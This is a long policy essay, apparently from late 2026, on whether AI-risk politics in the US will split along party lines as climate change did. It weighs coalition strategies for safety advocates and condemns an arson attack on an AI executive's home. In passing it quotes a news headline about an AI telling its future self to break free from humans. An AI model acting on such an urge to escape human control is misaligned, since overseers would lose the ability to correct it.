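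It is harder to tell how much of the real change came from Democrats. Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes how Fox News barely covered the subject until 2007, then ran stories portraying climate scientists as schemers in league with Gore and the United Nations. A Republican watching Fox that year saw Gore and the "hoax" charge together, so their effects would be hard to separate.

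The proposed remedies may also have helped make climate change a party issue. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told some people that climate change called for government regulation and others that the free market could deal with it. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those told about regulation accepted a scientific forecast of warming, compared with 55 percent of those told about the free market. People who dislike a remedy have a reason to doubt the problem. Republicans may likewise doubt AI risk if they hear about it mainly from people proposing a new federal department and a treaty with China.

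As the parties divided, climate news also became more political. Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, used software to analyse every climate article in major American newspapers over those years. Journalists mentioned scientists more often than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians more often in the 2000s, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*. The language around Republicans and Democrats also grew more distinct.

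Some Republicans continued to dissent from their party on climate for a time. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, campaigned for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Two years later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin, partly because of his views on climate. Other Republicans could see that they might lose their own primaries if they agreed with him.

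### Trump's September posts

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Hindustan Times reports that he called supporters of a slowdown "treasonists".

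Trump attributed warnings about AI to "the Radical Left Dumocrats," according to dpa-AFX's *Trump Dismisses AI Safety Fears As 'hoax'*. He also wrote that people who feared AI were "the same people" who had predicted that climate change would end the world. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he repeated the comparison a week later.

This is a much clearer cue than most Republican leaders gave on climate during the Bush years, and voters can understand it without knowing anything about AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump's list of hoaxes already included the Russia investigation and his impeachments, so supporters who reject those charges already have a way to think about AI. Basu also reports that David Sacks had portrayed the alarm as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden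 officials.

Trump was wrong about who was giving the warnings. Bannon is not a Democrat, and the researchers and chief executives who gave warnings that month were not speaking for the party. But an inaccurate cue can still sway people, because many who hear it will not check.

Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder argument. He said AI companies should "self-police" and that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", Hindustan Times reports. A Republican could accept this argument and still believe the danger is real. Johnson also told reporters that Trump might meet AI executives to discuss their responsibilities and "what role, if any", the government should have, according to Financial Express' *Fear plays into China's hands* (2026).

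The Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer called for urgent action. The leaders of the two parties had taken opposing positions within days of each other, which is how climate began to become a party issue. Voters may have started to follow their leaders, since Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. But some Democrats were already turning against AI before September, so Trump's posts cannot be the whole reason.

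### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the risk a hoax, Trump signed an agreement about it. The other signatories include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to AP, the agreement relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for future regulation.

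Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's "SI Force" (SI for Super Intelligence) has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The White House could still act against it in other ways. In June, for example, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

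The accord lets Republicans support outside audits without contradicting Trump, who has endorsed them. It also lets them tell voters that Congress has no need to act because the companies have already agreed to audits. Johnson's remarks about self-policing suggest that he would choose the second option.

The administration has gone further in overseeing advanced models than its language suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe a new bill from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, that would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would "in effect" put into law what the administration is already doing, even though one of Trump's executive orders rules out mandatory licensing. If they are right, the parties disagree less about whether officials should check powerful models than about whether Congress should set the timing and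 method by law or leave them to the president.

CNews' *Вице-президент США* (2026) reports that Trump also signed an order in late September telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". This could make a ban on superintelligence harder to explain, because someone who has learned the White House's term could think Sanders wants to ban the chatbot on their phone.

### Have Trump and Vance shifted since?

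Trump had not withdrawn his claim by early December. On 4 December AP reported that he still resisted anything that might hinder an industry he sees as an engine of the stock market. His accord and the auditor deadline changed what companies had to promise him, but they did not change what he told voters about the danger.

Vice President JD Vance is less consistent. In mid-September he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans "should not be scared", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). But he also said that companies should stop if they thought they were "building Frankenstein". The Christian broadcaster CBN put this remark in the headline of *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (CBN News, 2026), so part of its audience received Vance's warning.

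On 1 December, after the Republicans' election defeat, Vance spoke at Samford University in Alabama. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports that he told students God gave dominion over the earth to man and not to a machine, and that "man must be in control of the robots". CNews adds that he warned of extreme inequality, in which Americans could become something like hired slaves in their own country.

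Bannon could have given much of that speech. But Vance also said superintelligence would be "just fine", and the law he asked Congress to pass would protect free speech. He has moved towards the populists on inequality and human dignity without accepting that AI might escape control or that companies need new safety rules. Republicans who want such rules could still quote his religious language when they argue that people must stay in charge.

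After the election the Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, urged Republicans in a memo to change course on AI. An argument about losing seats can appeal to politicians who don't believe in extinction risk. But it works only if Republicans agree that AI helped defeat them. The New Republic reports that Vance instead cited Republican-aligned pollsters who had found four other issues decisive: affordability, the Iran war, "America First" and relations with Israel.

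### What Democrats stand to gain

Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies in 2026, and the party's new majorities give it the power to investigate them. On election night, when someone suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts replied that Democrats would "need to plant new forests" for all their subpoenas, Lau and colleagues report. Hearings can produce evidence that persuades members of both parties, but they can also turn into a contest in which Democrats attack executives close to Trump and Republicans defend them.

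A party that is winning votes with an issue has less reason to settle it. If Democrats pass a modest safety law with Republican help, they lose a contrast with Republicans that they could campaign on in the 2028 presidential election. They keep that contrast if they send Trump a strict bill and he vetoes it, but they get no law. Brad Carson of Public First Action predicts that "every single Democratic candidate" for president in 2028 will support some kind of pause, according to Hindustan Times. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that the candidates' support could push Republican voters away from a pause even if no Republican leader argued against one.

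Democrats have not fully committed to the role. On the day of Trump's posts, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, which aims to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry and promote "sensible" oversight. Ron Conway, a past donor to Leading the Future, funds the project. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, the Arizona congresswoman who wants a pause, said in November that action "can't wait until 2027".

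### Where AI differs from climate change

Coal and oil companies have long favoured Republicans, who represent many mining and drilling areas. AI companies have no such established tie to one party. Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, and many people in the industry are warning about the risk themselves. Financial Express reports that in July thousands of employees at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the government to get involved in regulating AI.

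AI risk could still become a party issue, because Trump has grown close to some AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November during a scandal over Chinese access to its chips, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Anthropic's relations with the administration are much worse, and ABC News notes that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. If voters come to see some AI companies as Republican and others as Democratic, they may judge a warning by which company gave it.

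AI accidents are also easier to see than a rise in average temperature. The Hugging Face break-in had a date, a victim and a company responsible, so nobody had to interpret decades of measurements to know that it happened. But COVID-19 was far more visible, and it still divided the parties. The Breakthrough Institute essay says that many Republican leaders first called the virus a hoax or no worse than flu, then took it more seriously as the situation worsened, and Republican opinion shifted with them. Later the two parties' messages diverged again, and so did their voters' behaviour. An AI disaster might unite the parties for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to pass a law.

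The most important difference from climate change is probably the opposition within Trump's own party. Republican voters can hear warnings about AI from Bannon and Hawley, while they heard warnings about climate change mostly from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula recommend using Republican messengers, citing evidence that Republican voters become less likely to deny climate science when Republican leaders endorse it. But McCain's example shows that the opposition may not last, and he had more authority in the party than Hawley has.

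Trump may find some Republican beliefs about AI harder to change than others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what political leaders said, and that those who followed the news were the most sceptical. Their views on evolution were unrelated to how much political news they received, probably because people learn about creation in church, long before they hear a politician discuss it. The belief that no machine should take humanity's place has similar religious roots, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction are new and technical, more like beliefs about the climate. If these comparisons hold, Trump could persuade many Republicans that AI will not kill them but fail to persuade them that superintelligence is a good idea.

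Agreement between the parties in the states is limited evidence that they will agree in Congress. The Breakthrough Institute essay cites surveys in which state and local policymakers from both parties broadly agreed that global warming was real and on what to do about it, yet the parties in Congress still divided. The same could happen with AI, despite Republican votes for Illinois's frontier-AI law.

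Like climate campaigners, AI-safety advocates need attention to get Congress to act, but Merkley and Stecula warn that an issue often becomes more partisan as it gets more attention. Climate campaigners never solved this problem. AI was less partisan partly because politicians used to ignore it.

### The campaign to ban human cloning

Climate change shows how agreement between left and right can be lost. Two left-right coalitions from the same decades lasted longer, but only one produced a major federal law.

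In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and politicians began to ask whether someone would clone a person. Religious conservatives opposed cloning because it treated human life as something to manufacture and the research would destroy embryos. Some people on the left opposed it too. Feminist health campaigners worried about companies paying women for their eggs, and some environmentalists feared that cloning would lead to genetically engineered children. In 2002 William Kristol, a conservative editor, and Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing critic of biotechnology, wrote a joint article calling for a ban.

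On 31 July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for a bill that would have banned all human cloning, with more than 60 Democrats in favour. The House passed a similar bill by 241 to 155 in February 2003. President Bush supported the ban, but the Senate passed neither bill, because many senators wanted to ban cloning to produce babies while letting scientists clone embryos for medical research. Orrin Hatch, a Utah conservative who opposed abortion, was one of them, and he sponsored a rival bill with the California Democrat Dianne Feinstein.

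Both bills would have made it a crime to create a cloned baby. Supporters of the full ban rejected the narrower bill because they thought it would let laboratories create embryos in order to destroy them, and supporters of research rejected the full ban. Neither side could get 60 votes in the Senate, and the United States still has no federal law against human cloning, even to create a baby, which almost everyone in the debate opposed.

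AI's critics could repeat this mistake. Nearly everyone in Congress would oppose a system that nobody can control, but members disagree about AI development that might lead to such a system and might also produce new medicines. If they vote down each other's bills, they may not pass even a rule requiring an off switch. The cloning coalition was lucky that its failure has done little visible harm, since no one is known to have cloned a human being since then. AI development is unlikely to stall in the same way.

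Cloning also became linked to an older party dispute. By the 2004 election, the Democrat John Kerry was attacking Bush over limits on stem-cell research, which voters could relate to their views on abortion. AI risk could become linked in the same way to the parties' disagreements about regulation, or to climate change itself, a connection Trump is trying to make.

### Criminal justice reform

In the 1980s and 1990s both parties competed to be tough on crime, and the number of Americans in prison rose steeply. In 2018 a Republican president signed a law to shorten some federal sentences. In their 2016 book *Prison Break*, David Dagan and Steven Teles explain how conservatives changed their minds.

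They give much of the credit to people whom other conservatives already trusted. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon who went to prison over Watergate, founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly, also went to prison and then worked for reform. Such people described prisons as another expensive government programme that failed, and spoke of redemption rather than racial injustice. Liberals could keep their own reasons for wanting fewer prisoners, so neither side had to move to the centre.

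Circumstances also helped prison reform. Crime had fallen since the early 1990s, so politicians had less to fear from appearing soft on it, and states were short of money. In 2007 Texas faced a forecast that it would need about 17,000 more prison places. State legislators Jerry Madden, a Republican, and John Whitmire, a Democrat, persuaded their colleagues to spend $241 million on treatment and alternatives to prison instead of building those places. Reformers elsewhere could then point to a conservative state as an example.

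The coalition won federal reforms one piece at a time. In 2003 Congress unanimously passed an act against prison rape. The Second Chance Act of 2008 funded programmes to help released prisoners, and in 2010 Congress narrowed the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine. A broader sentencing bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2015, but the full Senate never took it up. Trump then won the presidency on a promise of law and order, which seemed to end the effort. His son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had been in prison, helped change his mind. The First Step Act passed the Senate 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36 in December 2018.

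Trump's reversal is the most encouraging part of this story for AI-safety advocates. He had campaigned on the opposite position, and most Republicans followed him once he changed. Someone he trusts could conceivably persuade him to change his position on AI too, perhaps by presenting audits as Trump's achievement. He can already take credit for the accord.

Prison reform is a weaker precedent for AI in other respects. Conservatives who wanted smaller government had a reason to shrink prisons, but the same principle makes them wary of a new AI regulator. The reformers largely agreed on the remedy, fewer people in prison for less time, while Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. The reformers also had fifteen years between the prison rape law and the First Step Act, far longer than many AI researchers think governments have. And Texas was free to reform its prisons before other governments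 did, but the White House stopped Utah from taking the lead on AI.

Bipartisan support can weaken even after a law passes. Ron DeSantis voted for an early version of the First Step Act as a congressman, then called it a "jailbreak bill" when he ran for president in 2023, after violent crime had risen. An AI safety law that passed with Republican votes might similarly lose Republican support if it became unpopular or if China appeared to be catching up.

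### Signs to watch

For a left-right coalition, the share of Republicans who worry about AI risk matters more than the gap between the parties in polls. If Democrats grew more worried while Republicans stayed as they were, the gap would widen, but Congress would still answer to as many worried Republican voters as before. The coalition would lose support if fewer Republicans were worried. Pollsters would need to repeat the same question to detect that change.

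Republican sponsorship of AI bills is another early test of whether AI risk will become a party issue. By 4 December, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had turned their outline of the SAFE AI Act into a draft. Hashim and colleagues rank it among the strongest AI bills so far. Trump will have more reason to attack the bill if it starts moving through the House.

| What to watch | Polarisation is advancing if | Polarisation is receding if |
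|---|---|---|
| Republican opinion, on a repeated question | Fewer Republicans worry about losing control of AI | Republican worry holds steady or rises despite Trump |
| The 31 December auditor deadline | The White House ignores companies that miss it, and Republicans stop mentioning audits | The White House enforces it, and Republicans offer to put audits into law |
| The SAFE AI Act | Maloy withdraws, or no other Republican joins her | More Republicans sponsor it after Trump objects |
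| The first House vote on frontier safety in 2027 | Hardly any Republicans beyond the sponsors vote yes | Dozens of Republicans vote yes against Trump's wishes |
| The next serious AI incident | Party leaders blame each other | Both parties' leaders investigate the developer together |
| News coverage of AI risk | Politicians displace scientists, as they did on climate | Scientists and engineers remain the main voices |
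| Republican primaries in 2028 | Challengers attack members for supporting AI rules | Challengers attack members for siding with AI companies |

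## Should AI-safety advocates ally with populists?

AI-safety advocates should probably work with populists on particular bills but not depend on them. The best-known populists on the right kept warning about AI after Trump called the danger a hoax, so they were more consistent than their critics expected. But populists and people who fear extinction often want different laws, and populists have been much better at stopping bills than at passing them.

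Some advocates would rather bargain with the tech right, build a movement on the left, or avoid mass politics and work through experts.

### Recruiting the populist right

Geoffrey Miller spoke at the 2025 National Conservatism conference because Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Most people who campaign for AI safety lean left, and he thought they were ignoring allies who could reach the government. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many who worked for the administration. Miller hoped that conservative writers and broadcasters could counter the influence of David Sacks and Marc Andreessen.

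Critics within the AI-safety movement replied that loyalty to Trump unites his supporters more than any principle does, so most of these allies would leave if he decided that AI was good. One critic had more confidence in the Catholic Church as an ally, because its teaching on human dignity doesn't depend on a politician. He also suspected that many conservatives mainly disliked chatbots' liberal opinions, in which case a company could win them over with a conservative chatbot.

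Miller's defenders answer that someone who wants companies to stop building superintelligence can accept help from people who want this for other reasons. They compare this to the United States fighting Nazi Germany alongside the Soviet Union without sharing its other aims.

Trump's "hoax" post in September 2026 tested the critics' prediction. Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly the next day, and Hawley went on to investigate OpenAI. Ordinary Republican voters may have been more easily swayed, but no pollster is known to have asked them the same question about extinction before and after the post.

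Miller's argument about power has weakened since he made it. Populists often lost to the tech right inside the administration, as when Trump backed off an AI order in May 2026 after billionaires objected. Republicans have also lost Congress. Still, advocates who want a federal law can't ignore the right, because a safety bill needs the support of at least four Republican senators to reach a final vote.

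### Bargaining with the tech right

In October 2025 Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, proposed giving the technology industry relief from some state laws in return for federal transparency rules. He made the proposal in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) also published the essay, and Ball (2025) drafted a statute to go with it, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

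Developers that spent heavily on AI research would have to publish a safety report on how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how the company intends its model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children. A few large companies would have to do both, and others only one. Character.AI has many users but probably spends too little on research to have to publish a safety report. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but sells nothing to the public, so it would have to publish only the safety report.

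In return, for three years states could not pass new laws regulating AI developers on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. Laws that apply to every business, such as those on privacy and civil rights, would still cover AI, and people could still sue over harm. The limit on state laws would expire automatically, while the federal duties would stay.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht endorsed the trade but wanted safety advocates to get more from it, such as light testing before release. He was also willing to let preemption cover more than frontier safety. He predicted that as voters paid more attention to AI, politicians would focus on jobs and children, and both safety advocates and the tech right would lose influence. Safety advocates could join a larger coalition, but he doubted their partners would protect them. If dropping a frontier-safety clause would win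 the last few votes for a child-safety bill, a children's group would have little reason to refuse.

A week later Leicht argued that the likely alternative to the tech right was worse. The tech right brings Trump expertise and business ties but few voters in the states that decide elections, so he expected public anger about AI to weaken it and populists who understood the technology poorly to take its place. He saw proposals such as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill as self-promotion by lawmakers who did not have to govern, and warned against empowering populists because of their "current, incidental commitments". Hawley, for instance, was attacking technology companies long before he took up the risk of losing control of AI, and he could drop the newer subject if it stopped being useful to him.

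A deal could also leave the country without working rules for a time, because Congress can override state laws immediately but a federal regime takes years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a proposed federal framework and adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development and that no state was close to setting national policy across AI. These findings support narrow preemption better than the broader kind Leicht was willing to offer.

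Leicht argued that safety groups could limit the risk of a bad bargain by negotiating privately and committing themselves only once a bill looked likely to pass. He thought that even if the talks failed, Leading the Future would have less reason to treat safety advocates as its main enemy.

### Leicht's forecasts, a year later

Leicht correctly predicted that jobs, children and data centres would get most of the attention, but he was wrong that there were "no obvious mechanisms" by which frontier safety would become more prominent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks. The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation then led Congress to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. None of this has yet produced a federal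 law, so Leicht may still be right that attention alone is not enough.

He also expected Leading the Future to scare congressional offices away from safety groups, and doubted that safety advocates could raise enough money to stop it. They came closer than he expected, with Public First's committees spending about two-thirds as much on congressional candidates as Leading the Future's did. More than two dozen House members joined a caucus on AI safety after the election. Alex Bores's defeat may have frightened others away, but nobody can tell how many, because offices can decline meetings without announcing it.

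Leicht's warning that the terms would get worse after the midterms looks doubtful so far. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 included outside audits and a power to suspend dangerous models, neither of which Ball had offered. After the Democrats' victory, Lori Trahan also proposed letting stricter state laws stand. But these better terms may never become law, because Jay Obernolte has not accepted her changes and Trump could veto the bill. In August 2026 Leicht himself told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that both parties would enter 2027 feeling they had to act on AI.

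It is also unclear whether the tech right wanted a deal in 2025. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) describes a last-minute Republican attempt on 20 November to put preemption into the defence bill. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 offered little in return either. *The Federal AI Policy Framework* criticises the White House proposal for replacing the most important state laws with "essentially nothing" and for having no transparency requirements. Obernolte's draft that June was much closer to the trade Leicht had in mind, but many safety groups rejected it because they thought its preemption was too large a concession.

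A deal on Ball's terms would have put some disclosure rules in force sooner. It might also have stopped Illinois from passing its frontier law in 2026, because much of that law requires disclosure.

The word "incidental" fits some populists better than others. Hawley was still working on AI more than a year after his testing bill, and in November he voted against faster permits for data centres. Blackburn helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, but by January she was promoting a single federal rulebook. She had never opposed overriding state laws in principle. Advocates would do better to judge each politician's record than to trust or reject populists as a group.

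### Building on the left

The pseudonymous writer titotal thinks effective altruists contradict themselves by trying to keep AI out of party politics. They expect AI to change nearly every part of society, yet hope that careful wording will stop it from dividing the parties. titotal argues that AI's promoters have already sided with the right, and so expects opposition to settle on the left, where people already distrust big business and favour regulation. If safety advocates don't join that opposition, titotal thinks, others will lead it without them.

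*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* recommends recruiting unions, churches and No Kings, the protest movement against Trump, and proposes concern about concentrated power as common ground. *We are fighting a shared battle* similarly argues that people who worry about biased software and people who worry about extinction should unite, since they face the same companies. Unions could be especially useful because they already have members, money and organisers, and many of their members vote Republican.

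One objection is that the left will oppose AI companies whether or not safety advocates help, so persuading a conservative may achieve more. Another is that many left-wing critics think AI is overhyped, and someone who considers chatbots a scam is unlikely to fear superintelligence. An alliance could also drive Republicans away, as Merkley and Stecula found Democratic politicians had done on climate change.

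Safety advocates have already tried working with the left. In February 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, met Bernie Sanders at their institute in Berkeley. The next month Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". A month later, in *Seductive Salience*, he added that the two politicians would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing it suited their case against corporations. He thought safety advocates had only introduced them to the subject earlier and influenced what they said about it.

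*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes much of this. It summarises Leicht as arguing that a pause would appeal only to the two parties' radical wings, and that a version designed for them would leave out measures against extinction, such as export controls. A reader's comment on the essay points out that the Sanders bill does have an export clause. It would ban sales of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard humanity against "existential risks". Safety advocates may therefore have influenced the bill's text, though few countries could meet those conditions soon.

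A broad coalition for a pause would still have to decide what to pause. Leicht told ChinaTalk that someone who fears unemployment wants companies to stop putting AI into workplaces, and may not mind if they keep developing it internally. That could be the most dangerous outcome for someone who fears loss of control, because the systems would keep improving where fewer outsiders could see them. The same problem would arise with populists on the right.

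The November elections made the left a more valuable ally, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. But Democrats can't override Trump's veto without Republican votes, so a movement confined to the left would probably have more success in Democratic states than in Congress.

### Leaving politics to experts

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposed mass campaigning from either side. He argued that researchers keep changing their minds about which rules would help, while a movement's members tend to treat a change of demands as betrayal. If campaigners had united behind a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations on training runs, he wrote in September 2025, their demand would already be unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Greg Casar put the same number in their bill to ban superintelligence.

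Campaigners also need to see progress. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change their methods if the number doesn't fall, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expected members to drift towards causes with clearer results, such as protecting jobs.

He also feared that organised campaigning would discredit public concern that already existed. He thought the 2025 ban on state AI laws failed because senators believed the public's opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organised the calls to senators, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the callers as paid. He preferred small groups with a specific constituency and purpose, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images.

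Some of these arguments underestimate populists, whose movements can survive a change of demands. Nigel Farage kept much of the movement for Britain's exit from the European Union together after it had won, by giving it new demands and accusing the elite of betraying the old one. A movement's new demands may still be unwise, however.

John Sherman, who wants a broad movement, objects on moral grounds that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest danger to their families. Leicht replied that anyone may take part and that he opposes only deliberately manufacturing a movement. In *Seductive Salience* he added that elected representatives should first have a chance to work out a solution, and voters can then judge their record.

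This is a reasonable defence of letting Congress do technical work quietly. But Leicht also suggested that industry and safety groups could coordinate their political spending to keep some AI questions out of public debate for a while. Voters would then have little basis for judging politicians' records on those questions. *AI and Democratic Publics*, a paper Hahrie Han co-wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects more generally to models of democracy built on "disinterested individuals making reasoned arguments". In practice people gain influence by organising, so a rule against building movements would favour those who already have money or access.

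There is little research on whether campaigning works. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries with competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take political action and lowered support for the most extreme petitions. These results are discouraging for movement builders, but warnings about extinction might work differently from messages about the economy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, opponents of data centres and researchers who study catastrophic risk.

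Experts have not had much success on their own either. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy because banks frightened by the risk of hacking contacted his department, more than because of years of papers from safety researchers. He could act on the banks' concerns partly because people in government had begun to take the models seriously.

### Does an alliance help an ally's other causes?

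Bannon wants mass deportation, and an advocate who helps him on AI may also help him achieve that. The size of the effect depends on the kind of help. Two senators who vote the same way on one bill give each other very little. A joint event gives both speakers a larger audience and some respectability. Campaign money does the most for an ally's other causes, because a candidate of either party who wins with an AI-safety group's help will also vote on immigration, abortion, taxes and guns.

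The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union helped defeat Hitler, but it also left much of eastern Europe under Soviet control, and the people who lived there had not agreed to that. An immigrant could similarly object that an alliance with Bannon would harm immigrants without their consent.

Some advocates think the stakes justify an alliance with populists, because even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction would save thousands of lives on average, which would outweigh a good deal of harm elsewhere. But nobody can measure such a small change, so the same reasoning could justify an alliance with almost anyone. Advocates can reduce this problem by cooperating on a specific bill, giving the ally no money and continuing to criticise the ally's other aims.

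A bargain with the tech right also hurts people outside it. Ball's proposal would have stopped states from passing new laws to make developers prevent discrimination or protect users' mental health. Safety advocates would have gained disclosure rules partly by giving up protections that other people wanted.

### Different reasons for different audiences

Miller told the conservative conference that superintelligence was a false god. He is an agnostic who for decades considered himself an atheist, and he doesn't object to genetic screening of embryos. When a critic suggested that he was being manipulative by speaking as if he shared the audience's fears, Miller answered that he does oppose the kind of transhumanism that despises human beings as they are.

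Choosing which true reasons to give is ordinary persuasion. A doctor might warn one smoker about cancer and another about the cost of cigarettes. Persuasion becomes deception if the speaker gives reasons he thinks are false or hides something that would change the listener's decision. An advocate can check for deception by asking whether he would mind each audience hearing what he told the other.

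Miller does fairly well on this test. He published his speech for AI-safety readers and told the conservatives plainly that he thought extinction likely. But his religious language would have misled listeners who took it as a statement of faith.

Sherman's idea of reaching people through "side roads" is honest if a parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots can easily find out that the organisers' main concern is extinction. It would be dishonest to hide that from her until she had given money or signed a petition.

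Leicht's plan for private negotiations does worse. He suggested that groups with coalition partners to protect could voice "mild alibi reservations" about a preemption deal while telling congressional offices they would not fight it. Unions and children's groups would then believe that these groups were still on their side. Secrecy is normal in negotiations, but this plan also depends on partners misunderstanding what the group has done.

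### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, he had written online about extinction from AI, and officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack, but many social media users outside the AI-safety movement cheered it.

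Attacking a company's chief executive is not self-defence, though someone who believes the company is about to kill everyone may see it that way. Self-defence requires that force would remove the threat, and killing an executive would leave the company, its rivals and their models in place. The attacker would also be risking other people's lives on his own forecast, when even the experts who share his fear disagree widely about the odds. Most advocates would reject such an attack even if it were likely to work, because they think murder is wrong.

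Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate campaigning did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The argument is plausible but weakly supported. Such attacks are so rare that one or two cases could reverse the comparison, and climate campaigners seldom say that a few named companies could kill everyone within years.

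Leicht fears guilt by association. He cites research on environmental protest suggesting that vocal activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two groups as separate. That research is about protest rather than arson, and the groups are hard to keep separate when they share funders and speakers. Nobody has shown how the attack affected support for AI safety. Congressional interest grew later in 2026, but it might have grown faster without the attack.

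Movements can at least control their own language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down. Miller asked conservatives to treat developers of superintelligence as traitors to their nation. He wanted laws, treaties and social stigma rather than violence, but countries have often executed traitors, so some listeners could hear the word as a call for violence. Trump's word for people who want to slow AI down, "treasonists", carries the same danger.

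A movement that believes AI might kill everyone can still say so plainly. It should also say that violence is wrong, before an attack as well as after one, and hold its allies to the same standard.

### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement over strategy comes from disagreement about how likely extinction is and how soon it might come. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years will accept almost any help now and worry little about whether AI divides the parties in 2030. Leicht, who expects more time, acknowledges that people who see very high odds of doom will accept unreliable progress. Advocates may eventually learn who was right about the danger, but perhaps too late for it to guide their strategy.

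Other parts of the dispute are easier to test, though each one leaves a question of values that no study can answer:

| Dispute | What could settle the facts | What would still depend on values |
|---|---|---|
| Will right-wing populists hold firm against Trump? | Their votes on a safety bill he opposes | Whether to work with people who have other harmful aims |
| Was it right to refuse a preemption deal in 2025? | The terms of any federal law that passes, compared with Ball's | Whether advocates may trade away protections that other people need |
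| Does leadership from the left drive Republicans away? | Experiments that change only who gives the warning | Whether AI safety should be part of a wider fight against corporate power |
| Do mass movements lose sight of extinction? | Studies that follow recruits and the demands they defend | How much say the public should have while experts disagree |
| Does cooperation strengthen an ally's other causes? | The ally's audience, money and votes before and after | How much harm to those causes' victims a lower risk of extinction can justify |
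| Does campaigning prevent violence or encourage it? | Records of threats and attacks across many movements | Whether violence would be wrong even if it worked |
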